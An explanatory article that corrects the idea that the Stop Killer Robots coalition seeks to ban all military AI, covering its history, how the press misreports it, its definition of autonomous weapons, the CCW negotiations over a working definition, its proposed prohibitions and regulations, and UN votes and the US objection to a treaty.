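# The misconception that Stop Killer Robots seeks to ban all military AI

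## The campaign and how its aims are misreported

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition that seeks a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Once a person activates these weapons, they use sensors to find and attack targets without anyone approving each attack. Press reports and commentary often describe the coalition as a campaign to ban military AI, or at least "AI weapons" and drones. It does not ask for a ban on all military AI, although it does want states to stop, for now, using AI as the basis for choosing targets.

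### The coalition and the UN forums

Human Rights Watch and six other non-governmental organisations founded Stop Killer Robots in October 2012. A month later, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch considers the first major civil-society study of the dangers of removing human control from the use of force. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013. According to its *Campaign launch in London*, about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met for a day to agree on a first work plan, and the next day held a press conference, which the campaign promoted under the Twitter handle @BanKillerRobots.

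Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until 2021, with Mary Wareham as founding coordinator. In the early years, journalists tended to ask it for the campaign's view, and some reported the whole campaign as a Human Rights Watch project. It remains a member and sits on the steering committee, the group of member organisations that sets the coalition's direction. But it publishes its papers in its own name, so a quotation from one of them is not automatically coalition policy.

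Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* reports that the coalition ended the year with 301 member organisations in 76 countries. Nicole van Rooijen, who came from the International Committee of the Red Cross, has been executive director since January 2025. In August 2025 the campaign began operating as an independent association in Geneva; until then a member organisation, Mines Action Canada, had handled its money and staff. Van Rooijen reported that the campaign, which at first worked solely on autonomous weapons, now also works on AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems, meaning software that recommends targets or actions to people but does not fire weapons itself. A treaty on autonomous weapons is still the campaign's main objective.

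Military AI is a much larger category than autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a range that includes logistics, training, predictive maintenance, command and control, and the weapons themselves. Much of this range has no role in a decision to fire. An autonomous weapon also need not use AI, because Stop Killer Robots defines such weapons by what triggers the attack, regardless of whether the software counts as AI.

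Most of the diplomacy has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that opened for signature in 1981 and now has 128 member states. Its protocols cover particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, which a 1995 protocol bans. CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Their expert group had a mandate for 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that this wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

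In the UN General Assembly, every member state has a vote and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, but it can start treaty talks. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Its disarmament committee passed a fourth on 29 October 2026, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*. The Assembly also opened its own discussions on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*.

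Diplomats already treat military AI in general and autonomous weapons as separate subjects, though headlines conflate them. The UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026, as SIPRI notes, and states met for these in Geneva in June under a different resolution from the one on autonomous weapons.

### Where reports claim too much

On 16 November 2026, the day a five-yearly CCW review conference opened, Edwards (2026) reported in *Newsweek*, in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, that Washington would probably oppose talks on a treaty "restricting autonomous weapons". Edwards explained that delegates would decide only whether to start negotiations, and reported Human Rights Watch's call to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, but the headline omits both points.

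Whether the headline is wrong depends on what "killer robots" means. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Stop Killer Robots uses the term only for the autonomous weapons it thinks states should prohibit. In that sense the coalition does want a "global ban on killer robots", a phrase its own website uses. Most newspaper readers will take "killer robots" to mean any autonomous weapon, and then the headline overstates the aim, because the coalition asks for a mixture of prohibitions and regulations "rather than a full 'ban'". Common Dreams' headline from four days earlier, *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty to Restrict* (2026), is accurate on either meaning because it uses the verb "restrict".

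A second habit, which began on the day the campaign launched, is to write "AI" where the campaign wrote "autonomous". Space Daily's *Rights group launches campaign to ban 'killer robots'* (2013), an AFP wire story, described a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on artificially intelligent weapons. The quoted words come from the launch statement, which survives as Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), but the statement applied them to "fully autonomous weapons", able to select and attack targets "without any human intervention". A gunsight that uses image recognition to track a target, and fires when a soldier gives the command, fits AFP's description, but the campaign never set out to ban it.

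Brown made the same mistake in *Ban Killer Robots Before It's Too Late, Experts Warn the UN*, an *Inverse* article published during the Geneva talks of November 2017. Brown described a ban on "artificial intelligence-powered machines capable of killing humans", which would include a remotely piloted drone with AI navigation. Directly below, Brown quoted Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesperson for the campaign, who was talking only about submarines, jets and tanks that find their own targets and attack "without the involvement of meaningful human decisions".

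Editors and writers still use the shorthand. After the 2026 conference ended on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate a treaty, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) and *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) both used it. The harm is smaller here because Løvold wrote of "legal rules" and CNA of reining in the weapons, and neither headline mentions a ban.

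Drones also caused confusion, because armed drones operated by people were already in the news when the campaign began. In May 2013 a post on OxPol, an Oxford University politics blog, gave the aim as pre-emptively banning "autonomous robots, most importantly autonomous unmanned aerial vehicles". This omits the word "weapons" and treats aircraft as the main concern. Interviews in Mother Jones' *Lethal Battlefield Robots*, from the same month, correct both errors. Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division, talked about armoured vehicles as well as stealth bombers. Sharkey said, "I'm not against autonomous robots—my vacuum is an autonomous robot", and explained that the objection was to "the kill function".

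That October a writer for Vice went further and counted weapons controlled by people among the campaign's defeats. The writer described a bad month for "the anti-killer robot crowd", citing a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun and an Amnesty International report that American drone strikes had killed up to 900 civilians. The writer then conceded that neither weapon was autonomous. Organisations in the coalition may well object to drone strikes, but on other grounds and in other campaigns.

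Some early accounts correctly distinguished existing drones from the weapons the campaign opposes. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* separated remotely controlled drones, with humans still "in the loop", from the future weapons that worried the campaigners. The Nobel Women's Initiative, in a profile of the campaign's spokeswoman Jody Williams, summarised the distinction as "Killer robots are not drones." That slogan is a little too simple, because an uncrewed aircraft that picks its own targets is both a drone and an autonomous weapon. Amnesty International warns of such drones in a petition.

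No prominent official or journalist seems to have explicitly claimed that Stop Killer Robots wants to ban all military AI, and the misconception is best understood as a loose reading of narrower statements. The closest approach is a 2026 CADE headline, *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*, which could mislead someone who read only the headline. The article correctly reports a narrower demand, from a joint statement that Stop Killer Robots signed with Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and many others. In that statement, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), the signatories call for a halt to AI in the military "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. They ask only that the other AI systems companies and states provide not contribute to violations of international law, so they evidently expect the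 supply of such systems to continue.

American officials have made a related argument, that new rules would hold back useful technology. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, from about 2019, reports Washington's worry that premature regulation could dampen AI research. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quoted, the United States warned against hampering "responsible innovation". One can object to the treaty on these grounds without misreading the campaign, but when others repeat the objection, it easily turns into the idea that the campaigners are against the technology.

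Sharkey tried to prevent this misconception in 2017, when he said the campaign "does not wish to ban autonomous systems in the civilian or military world" (The Irish News, *Scientists warn of dangers of 'killer' AI drones in dystopian film*, 2017). Out of context, that sentence is misleading in the opposite direction, because autonomous weapons are also autonomous systems and the campaign was then asking all nations to ban lethal ones.

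### Where reports claim too little

Accounts that understate the campaign's aims are just as common, and many of them were accurate when written. At the campaign's launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) itself described fully autonomous weapons as "potential future weapons". Mother Jones reported that "warbots" did not exist yet, and according to The Irish News, the campaign still agreed in 2017 that the technology was in the future. By November 2026, an Amnesty International programme director was calling these weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat", Common Dreams reported.

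How far practice has moved is less certain than that quotation suggests. The coalition's published answers are undated, but the latest news they mention is a UN resolution of November 2023. In them, the coalition wrote that there were not yet verified reports of anyone using a weapon that chooses its target, and the time and place of attack, from sensor data without human approval, though numerous states had deployed "precursor systems". In June 2026 Human Rights Watch listed Ukraine's Saker Scout, Russia's Lancet and Israel's Harpy as autonomous weapons with AI in their critical functions. The two accounts may differ partly because time has passed, and surely differ partly because outsiders find it hard to verify what a given weapon does by itself, a difficulty the coalition acknowledges. Either way, the 2013 formula of a "pre-emptive ban", which summaries of the campaign still repeat, is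 out of date, because the weapons are arriving and a ban is now only part of what the campaign demands.

Reports also tend to describe the campaign as if it were only about war. Even Common Dreams, whose headline was careful, summarised the proposal as a treaty restricting killer robots "in battle". The choice of forum probably contributes to this, because the CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict. Campaigners have complained about the omission for more than a decade. During CCW talks in April 2015, Amnesty International's Rasha Abdul Rahim said that people were "widely" overlooking the likelihood of police use, and called for a ban covering both the battlefield and policing (*Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk*, 2015). The coalition has since added this point to its goals, and Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* commits it to building norms against autonomous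 killing "in warfare, policing, border control and other circumstances".

The belief that the campaign opposes only weapons outside human control is more persistent. Well-informed people offer it as the correction to the "ban all military AI" story, and they have a good source for it. At a CCW meeting in April 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) told delegates that for the campaign a requirement of meaningful human control was "the same thing as a prohibition" on lethal autonomous weapons. Meaningful human control means, roughly, that the user understands the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee and limit what it will do. Requiring such control amounts to banning autonomous weapons if all of them lack it.

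The coalition no longer reasons that way. It now accepts that people can use some autonomous weapons with meaningful human control, and it wants rules to ensure that they do. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot use with such control, and also any that target people, however much control the user has. Saying that the campaign is "only against weapons without human control" therefore leaves out the second prohibition and the proposed rules.

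Scientific American also understated the campaign's aims in the same period, when the coalition had 89 member organisations. It reported that the ban "would be limited to offensive weaponry" and would spare antimissile systems that fire automatically at an incoming warhead. The magazine attributed this to the campaign, and it may have been a fair account of what the campaign then wanted to ban. The present proposal does not distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons. A battery that detects a warhead and fires without further approval fits the coalition's definition of an autonomous weapon, so the treaty would cover it, most likely as a weapon that states may keep if they obey limits on where, when and how long they operate it.

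## Which weapons count as autonomous

The missile battery falls under the proposed treaty because Stop Killer Robots defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks based on sensor input "rather than an immediate human command".

### The definition, clause by clause

A weapon can be autonomous even though a human set it up. The definition begins with a person activating the weapon by launching it, switching it on or putting it in place. That person has usually also set what it should look for. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) explains that specialists widely assume such weapons do not define their own target sets. For example, an operator might set one to find enemy vehicles that match certain parameters, and it then searches its area for them.

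To count as autonomous, a weapon must be able to apply force for some period after activation without further human approval. The campaign sets no minimum length for this period. Its wording suggests that a weapon is not excluded just because an operator watches it and can stop it, since the weapon still doesn't need the operator's approval to apply force. The Pentagon definition in the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) explicitly includes "human-supervised" weapons that operators can override.

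After a user activates an autonomous weapon, its processing of sensor data determines exactly what it attacks, when and where. This separates autonomous weapons from ordinary munitions. A gun crew can't call back an artillery shell in flight, but they decide where it will land before they fire. The user of an autonomous weapon knows only roughly what it will hit and where.

None of these clauses mentions AI. The campaign's then coordinator wrote in *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots*, a Human Rights Watch essay from before 2021, that the coalition "does not oppose military use of autonomy and technologies relating to artificial intelligence".

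The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, fits the definition. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, long before today's machine learning. Sari notes that it does everything from searching for a target to checking that the target has been destroyed without operator input.

Landmines are a borderline case. A person lays the mine, and a simple sensor later determines whom it hits and when, so it fits the category on a literal reading. Human Rights Watch's essay called mines automatic rather than autonomous because their response to a threshold is easily predictable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *International humanitarian law and the use of drones in armed conflict* that a mine dropped by a drone could be an autonomous weapon "in some circumstances".

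### Seven test cases

The table applies the definition to seven systems. Classifications marked "published" come from Stop Killer Robots' answers to common questions, and those marked "inferred" follow from the definition.

| System | What triggers an attack | Autonomous weapon? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted Reaper drone | The crew's decision to fire | No | Inferred |
| Drone that flies itself but needs approval to fire | A person's approval | No | Published, for all "approval based systems" |
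| SMASH-type rifle sight | A person's command, at a target that person chose | No | Published |
| Bomb-disposal robot | Nothing, because it does not attack | No | Published, as a robot for "other military purposes" |
| Target-recommendation software | Nothing in the software, which only advises | No | Published |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Radar detection of an incoming missile | Yes | Inferred |
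| Loitering munition that picks its own target | A match between sensor data and a target profile | Yes | Inferred |

The Reaper drone causes confusion because, as Human Rights Watch observed, it can take off, land and fly to set points without a pilot's help. But a person still makes the final decision to fire. The ICRC compares drone operators to the pilots of crewed aircraft, since both identify the targets and control the weapons. It adds that some drones could have autonomous capabilities that would make them autonomous weapons.

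Human approval is often just a setting, so the second verdict is less secure than it looks. Human Rights Watch described a South Korean sentry gun, the Samsung SGR-1, whose sensors detect movement and alert a command centre, where soldiers decide whether to fire. One of the gun's developers said that the original version could fire automatically and that customers had asked for safeguards. The same gun would be an autonomous weapon if automatic fire were restored. The campaign's verdict therefore applies to how a weapon is operated, which an outsider could not tell by looking at the gun.

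SmartShooter's SMASH and similar products from AimLock are gunsights of the kind that AFP wrongly described as covered by the ban. They may use image recognition, but Stop Killer Robots does not count them as autonomous weapons, because a human decides to attack. It still objects to them on moral and legal grounds, including "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data that others then use to harm them.

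Stop Killer Robots puts bomb-disposal robots in the same category as machines for transport, mine clearance, and search and rescue. It worries that someone will arm such robots, and an armed one would count as autonomous only if it met the same criteria as any other weapon. The campaign says that target-recommendation systems "are not weapons" and would not fall under the treaty. Sari also distinguishes these systems from weapons.

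Missile defences and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target, most clearly meet the definition. Sari lists two Israeli loitering munitions, Harpy and HAROP, alongside the Phalanx. But a loitering munition is autonomous only if it uses its sensors to choose the target. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the CCW, the United States gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. American policy classes the missile as semi-autonomous if the operator fires it at a tank they have identified, but as autonomous if they send it to loiter over an area and find a tank itself.

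Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is harder to classify. According to Human Rights Watch, an operator initially selects the target, but the missile then flies several hundred miles out of contact before it identifies and attacks an enemy ship. The Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous. A person chooses the object of the attack, but sensors determine the exact time and place and could select the wrong ship. The campaign's definition lists object, time and place together, and leaves open whether a weapon counts as autonomous when a person determines one and sensors determine the others.

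### Jenks's objection

Chris Jenks, a specialist in armed conflict at Southern Methodist University who had earlier researched drones for the Pentagon, argued against the campaign on the grounds that existing weapons fit the definition. His argument appeared in *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?*, an Inverse article from about 2017.

Jenks started from the working definition of the time, which covered any system able to "select and engage targets without human intervention", and argued that weapons already in service fit it, including the American Patriot missile defence system. A ban on everything within the definition would make states retire existing weapons, which Jenks thought unrealistic. If the campaigners meant to exempt those weapons, Jenks argued, they were ignoring robots that had already killed people and could hardly call their ban pre-emptive. In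 2003, during the Iraq War, a Patriot system mistook a British fighter for a missile and shot it down, killing two pilots.

Jenks also said that existing drones fit the definition, which is wrong for any drone whose operator decides to fire. The case for counting Patriot is much stronger. Human Rights Watch's own essay cited the Dutch government, which described Patriot and the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun, as able to operate automatically "to a large extent" while their operators watch.

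Mary Wareham, then the campaign's coordinator, replied in the same article that Patriot was "absolutely not" within the proposed ban, and that governments would decide the definitions. Her reply did not explain which part of the definition excluded Patriot. Human Rights Watch's essay offered a possible answer by distinguishing automatic weapons from autonomous ones. Automatic weapons follow pre-programmed commands in a structured environment, while autonomous weapons have more freedom to determine their actions in an open one. The distinction is useful because users can predict much better what an automatic weapon will do. But it is a matter of degree, and the words "select and engage" do not express it, so Jenks had the stronger argument.

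Stop Killer Robots now has a better reply to Jenks, because it no longer wants to ban every weapon that fits its definition. It argues that a mixture of prohibitions and regulations would be "broader in scope than a ban". Under this approach, a weapon could fit the definition and stay in service with limits, so Jenks's inference that any weapon fitting the definition must be banned no longer holds.

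The new reply does not work for the older wording. In the essay from before 2021, Human Rights Watch reported that the campaign urged states to "ban rather than regulate" fully autonomous weapons, because a complete prohibition would be clearer and easier to enforce. Wareham warned in *Inverse* that partial bans could become "rabbit holes". Jenks's dilemma was real while the campaign wanted to ban every weapon that met its definition, and the campaign resolved it by changing the proposal. Part of the objection still holds, because the current proposal would prohibit a sentry gun that fires at people by itself, however long a state had owned it.

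### The dispute over the same definition at the UN

Jenks suspected that vague definitions suited governments that cared more about appearing to reach an agreement than about reaching one. Governments at the CCW were still arguing over their definition in September 2025, when Liu (2025) listed it among the main disagreements in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) includes two revisions of the passage defining these weapons, then called Box I, from consecutive days of the September session.

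*Rolling text* (2025), the chair's December draft for the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), used a definition close to the campaign's. It covered a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if an operator had set the parameters of its targets.

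Stop Killer Robots wanted the word "lethal" removed, arguing in *Box I* (2025), its statement to the September session, that lethality is an effect of a weapon rather than a characteristic. A weapon that destroys an empty vehicle, or injures people without killing them, can work in the same way as one that kills. The December draft kept the word but added that a weapon counts even if someone uses it in a way that causes no deaths.

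States reopened the matter on 31 August 2026, at the start of the group's final week. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea wanted to add "lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the main sentence. Panama replied that humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and protects civilian objects. Ireland thought the addition would upset the compromise in the text.

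The group adopted its report on 4 September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the final wording of what had become paragraph 25. The paragraph describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator and "in a way that results in loss of life".

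Those who wanted death in the main sentence succeeded, but the words "capable of" limit what they gained. In another United Nations transcript, the chair stated before the adoption that these words apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. A weapon that can kill is therefore covered even when its user aims it only at objects. The chair added that a weapon's design purpose and primary function make no difference, and that the group had considered proposals to use them but had not adopted them. A defensive purpose therefore does not exclude a missile defence system from paragraph 25, and the 2003 shootdown leaves little doubt that Patriot can kill.

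Paragraph 25 may be wider than the campaign's definition on this point. Read literally, it covers a sentry gun that can fire automatically, even if its owner has set it to wait for approval.

Campaigners had a different concern about the word "identify". In January 2026 Human Rights Watch told the group that the term could narrow the range of weapons covered, but the final text kept it. The American and ICRC definitions include only selecting and engaging targets. Adding "identify" to those verbs with "and" lets a government argue that a weapon isn't covered if a person or another system identified the target.

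A further sentence excludes weapons that attack a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen. Delegates had in mind "fire-and-forget" weapons, which need no guidance after launch. Ireland feared a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target grows less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine each one. The chair kept the original wording but recorded a narrow reading, under which the attackers must themselves identify a particular group, such as a formation, and not just a category from which the weapon chooses. On this reading, paragraph 25 would probably not cover the anti-ship missile if its operator had chosen the ship.

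Sari, who also wrote the *EJIL: Talk!* article, thinks the final text may cover too much in another respect. The earlier phrase "functionally integrated" excluded equipment that a weapon can do without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair considered the replacement, "operating together", equivalent, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors and analytical software, equipment that is not itself a weapon might count as part of one just because it could feed data into an attack. SIPRI had concluded that the earlier draft would not cover AI decision-support systems. That still seems right for software that advises a person, but less certain for software that passes targets straight to an autonomous weapon.

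The campaign and the ICRC both pressed for a broad description because a weapon outside it would escape the regulations as well as the prohibitions. Stop Killer Robots said that states must formulate both kinds of rules "within the discussion of a wide scope of systems". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called paragraph 25 the foundation for all later provisions and urged states not to reduce its scope. Neither organization was asking to ban every weapon the paragraph covers, just as the campaign does not seek to ban all military AI.

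Paragraph 25 is a non-binding working description. Turkey stated for the record that it considers the paragraph descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. The campaign had wanted states to settle a legal definition during treaty negotiations, but the November review conference gave them no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

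## What the proposed treaty would ban, and how states have responded

Governments have not agreed to negotiate a treaty, so the ban is only a proposal. Stop Killer Robots has published the elements it wants in a treaty, but it does not appear to have issued full draft articles, meaning numbered clauses that governments could sign. Governments wrote the "Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems" that Reaching Critical Will lists among the working papers for the 2025 expert group.

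### From the 2019 elements to the current policy

The treaty elements the campaign published in 2019 had three parts. A general obligation would require states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Prohibitions would cover weapons that select and attack targets and by their nature raise fundamental moral or legal problems. Positive obligations would require states to take specified steps to ensure that people keep control of all other weapons that select and attack targets.

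Stop Killer Robots' current policy keeps this structure and is more specific about the two prohibitions. One covers weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, such as those whose area or duration of operation the user cannot limit, and those whose mission could change without human approval, for instance by switching to another type of target. The other covers autonomous weapons that target people, "even when used with human control".

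States could keep all other autonomous weapons but would have to follow rules on how they design, develop and use them. In its answers to common questions, Stop Killer Robots asks for rules that would make these weapons predictable and understandable and limit where and how long they operate.

This policy does not ban AI by name, but some kinds of AI could make a weapon illegal. The campaign argues that people cannot really control technology that adapts its own programming, so a weapon that kept learning after launch would almost certainly be banned. It also objects to "black box" systems, whose users cannot find out why the software reached a decision. That objection could cover many more weapons, because even engineers often cannot fully explain why an image-recognition model labelled a shape as a tank. The policy does not specify how much a user must understand. If the treaty required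 a full explanation of each decision, it would rule out many autonomous weapons that use modern AI, but many could stay if thorough testing were enough.

### Three weapons under the proposal

The treaty would most likely regulate a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, not ban it. The crew switches the gun on during an attack and restricts it to fast objects approaching from one direction. It is an autonomous weapon because radar triggers each shot, but it does not target people, and the crew limits where and how long it operates. This classification is an inference, since the campaign's policy gives no example of a permitted weapon. Under the regulations, the crew would have to know what else was in the air. Leaving the gun on automatic beside a busy civilian flight path could break the rules even though the gun was legal.

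It is harder to say whether the ban would cover the same gun firing at a crewed aircraft. The campaign objects to "processing people through sensors", which suggests that it has in mind weapons that detect human beings, and a radar that identifies a jet by its speed does not detect the pilot inside. But Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", in Edwards's paraphrase. A government could read that wording as covering crewed aircraft, so negotiators would have to decide whether it does.

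The campaign would ban a munition that searches for and attacks military vehicles if its user cannot limit where or for how long it operates. Military vehicles are usually lawful targets, but a commander who launches such a munition cannot know which vehicles it will find or who will be near them.

The ban would apply because the user cannot set limits. If the manufacturer added a timer and a boundary that the munition could not cross, the weapon might be regulated instead of banned. A commander who then set the boundary around a whole country would probably be breaking the regulations, even though the weapon itself was legal. This part of the proposal is therefore partly a demand for different designs, which a manufacturer could meet without giving up autonomy.

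The campaign would ban a sentry gun that detects people and fires at them while a supervisor watches, and no such redesign would change that. The ban would apply even if the supervisor understood the gun perfectly, confined it to a small area and could stop it at any moment. Better accuracy would not help either, because the campaign considers such weapons dehumanising to "civilian and military victims alike". A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy fighter, but under the treaty no state could use a weapon that fires automatically when a sensor reading matches a stored description of a person. The owner could keep the gun only by setting it to wait for a person's approval before each attack.

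### What the campaign has meant by "ban"

From 2013 until about 2020, the campaign asked for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2018 campaigners described that ban and a requirement of human control as "two sides of the same coin", because they assumed that all fully autonomous weapons lacked such control.

The 2019 elements no longer fit the assumption that people cannot control any weapon that selects its own targets. If that were true, the prohibitions would cover all such weapons and leave nothing for the positive obligations to regulate. The campaign had therefore accepted, at least implicitly, that people could control some of these weapons, though it and its members kept publicly calling for a ban. Its published answers have since dropped the demand for a full ban.

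The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" also covered the whole category in 2013, but Stop Killer Robots now sometimes uses it only for autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. Someone comparing old and new statements could find the same call to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and not notice that it now applies to a smaller group.

Stop Killer Robots made the change mainly because a simple ban would leave every weapon outside it without new rules. The campaign also expects that a clear prohibition, such as one on targeting people, would influence states that do not join the treaty at first.

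Its website nevertheless invites visitors to sign a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots". That is consistent with the policy, given the campaign's narrow meaning of "killer robots", though it leaves out the regulations. The wording is easy to misread because "killer robots" does not sound like part of a larger category, as "dangerous toys" does.

Even the campaign's allies use the term more broadly. In December 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) equated "killer robots" with lethal autonomous weapons systems in general and called for "a new treaty to ban them". A journalist relying on that sentence could report in good faith that campaigners wanted a full ban. Official papers also still use the old wording. The Congressional Research Service (2025) stated in a briefing for the US Congress that about 165 non-governmental organisations had called for a "preemptive ban". That figure is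 probably an old count of the coalition's members.

### The talks in Geneva

The campaign has supported the CCW expert group's draft as a starting point for a treaty, although the draft lacks one of the two main prohibitions the campaign seeks. In its August 2026 briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, Stop Killer Robots told governments that the text contained useful elements for rules on human control. But it said states had not dealt with autonomous weapons that target people, and that "these must be prohibited". It also worried that delegates were so focused on compliance with existing law that they might play down the broader importance of human control. It wanted them to address both issues in treaty negotiations, which it thought could be finished within a year.

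Support for using the draft in this way grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. That November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) repeated this position in a working paper on behalf of 44 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan. By 4 September 2026 the total had reached 76, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Of these, 70 belonged to the CCW, more than half its members.

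Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring team, counts 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument in general, but some of the 76 that would negotiate on the draft have not explicitly said that the result should be binding. Opinion was more divided among the most active delegations. Of the 26 countries that spoke most in the March 2026 session, 13 supported a legal instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

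Because the forum works by consensus, those eight could block the majority. On 16 November, the day the review conference opened, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the US and Russia looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. According to Løvold, Russia blocked the agenda that day. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published a count of supporters, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference overran into Saturday 21 November, when Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

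States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This is some progress, because the group's earlier mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", not the instrument itself. But the agreement left open whether the rules would be legally binding, as CNA reported, and any government can still block them. Løvold expects further delaying tactics if states try to adopt the result as a binding protocol.

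The campaign had asked for "nothing less than" a move to negotiating a binding instrument, and the conference failed by that standard. The campaign's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The outcome contains no promise to prohibit weapons that target people, so even if states agree on an instrument, it could fall well short of what the campaign wants.

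In its August briefing, the campaign had described a way around the veto within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all members for their views. If a majority (at least 65) agrees, a negotiating conference follows, which states outside the CCW can attend. The 70 members that accept the draft as a basis for talks would be enough, but some that are willing to negotiate alongside Russia and the United States might not convene a conference over those two countries' objections. The campaign does not insist on a particular forum, and told states that starting negotiations mattered more than the route.

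### Votes in the General Assembly

States vote twice on each General Assembly resolution about autonomous weapons. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually follows in December. The table lists votes in favour, plus votes against and abstentions where available.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
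|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164 (5 against, 8 abstaining) | 152 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161 (3 against, 13 abstaining) | 166 (3 against, 15 abstaining) |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156 | 164 (6 against, 7 abstaining) |
| 2026 | Not yet numbered | 163 | No result found by 5 December |

The Future of Life Institute (2024) reports the 2023 committee vote, and Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports both 2024 votes. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the Assembly's vote on resolution 80/57. Stop Killer Robots published the 2025 committee figure, and its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the latest one, from 29 October 2026.

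Small changes between these numbers mean little. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributed the rise from 161 to 166 yes votes in 2024 to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Podar gave the full Assembly's figure for 2023 as 152.

The votes show wide agreement that the UN should deal with autonomous weapons, but they are weak evidence of support for the campaign's treaty. None of the resolutions prohibits a weapon. The main practical result of the 2024 resolution was a round of informal talks in New York, and a government could vote for talks without wanting any ban. This helps explain why over 160 states vote in favour, while the campaign counts 130 that support a binding instrument and 76 that would negotiate on the Geneva draft.

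### The American objection and the campaign's reply

The United States argued against a treaty in the working paper of 4 November 2026 that Edwards reported. It said that international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, already applies to autonomous weapons. The CCW exists to restrict weapons that injure people excessively or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The United States said nobody had established that autonomous weapons inherently do either, or that they need new prohibitions. It also argued that weapons with autonomous functions can pose less risk to civilians than weapons without them. A missile that recognises tanks, for example, might kill fewer bystanders than a barrage of unguided shells.

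Washington also objected to using a treaty as the form for new rules. It argued that governments could adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology changed, and that a treaty would create a separate set of laws for the countries that ratified it. It proposed that the expert group spend five more years developing a non-binding instrument. That timetable is hard to reconcile with the argument about speed, because the campaign was asking for one year of negotiations.

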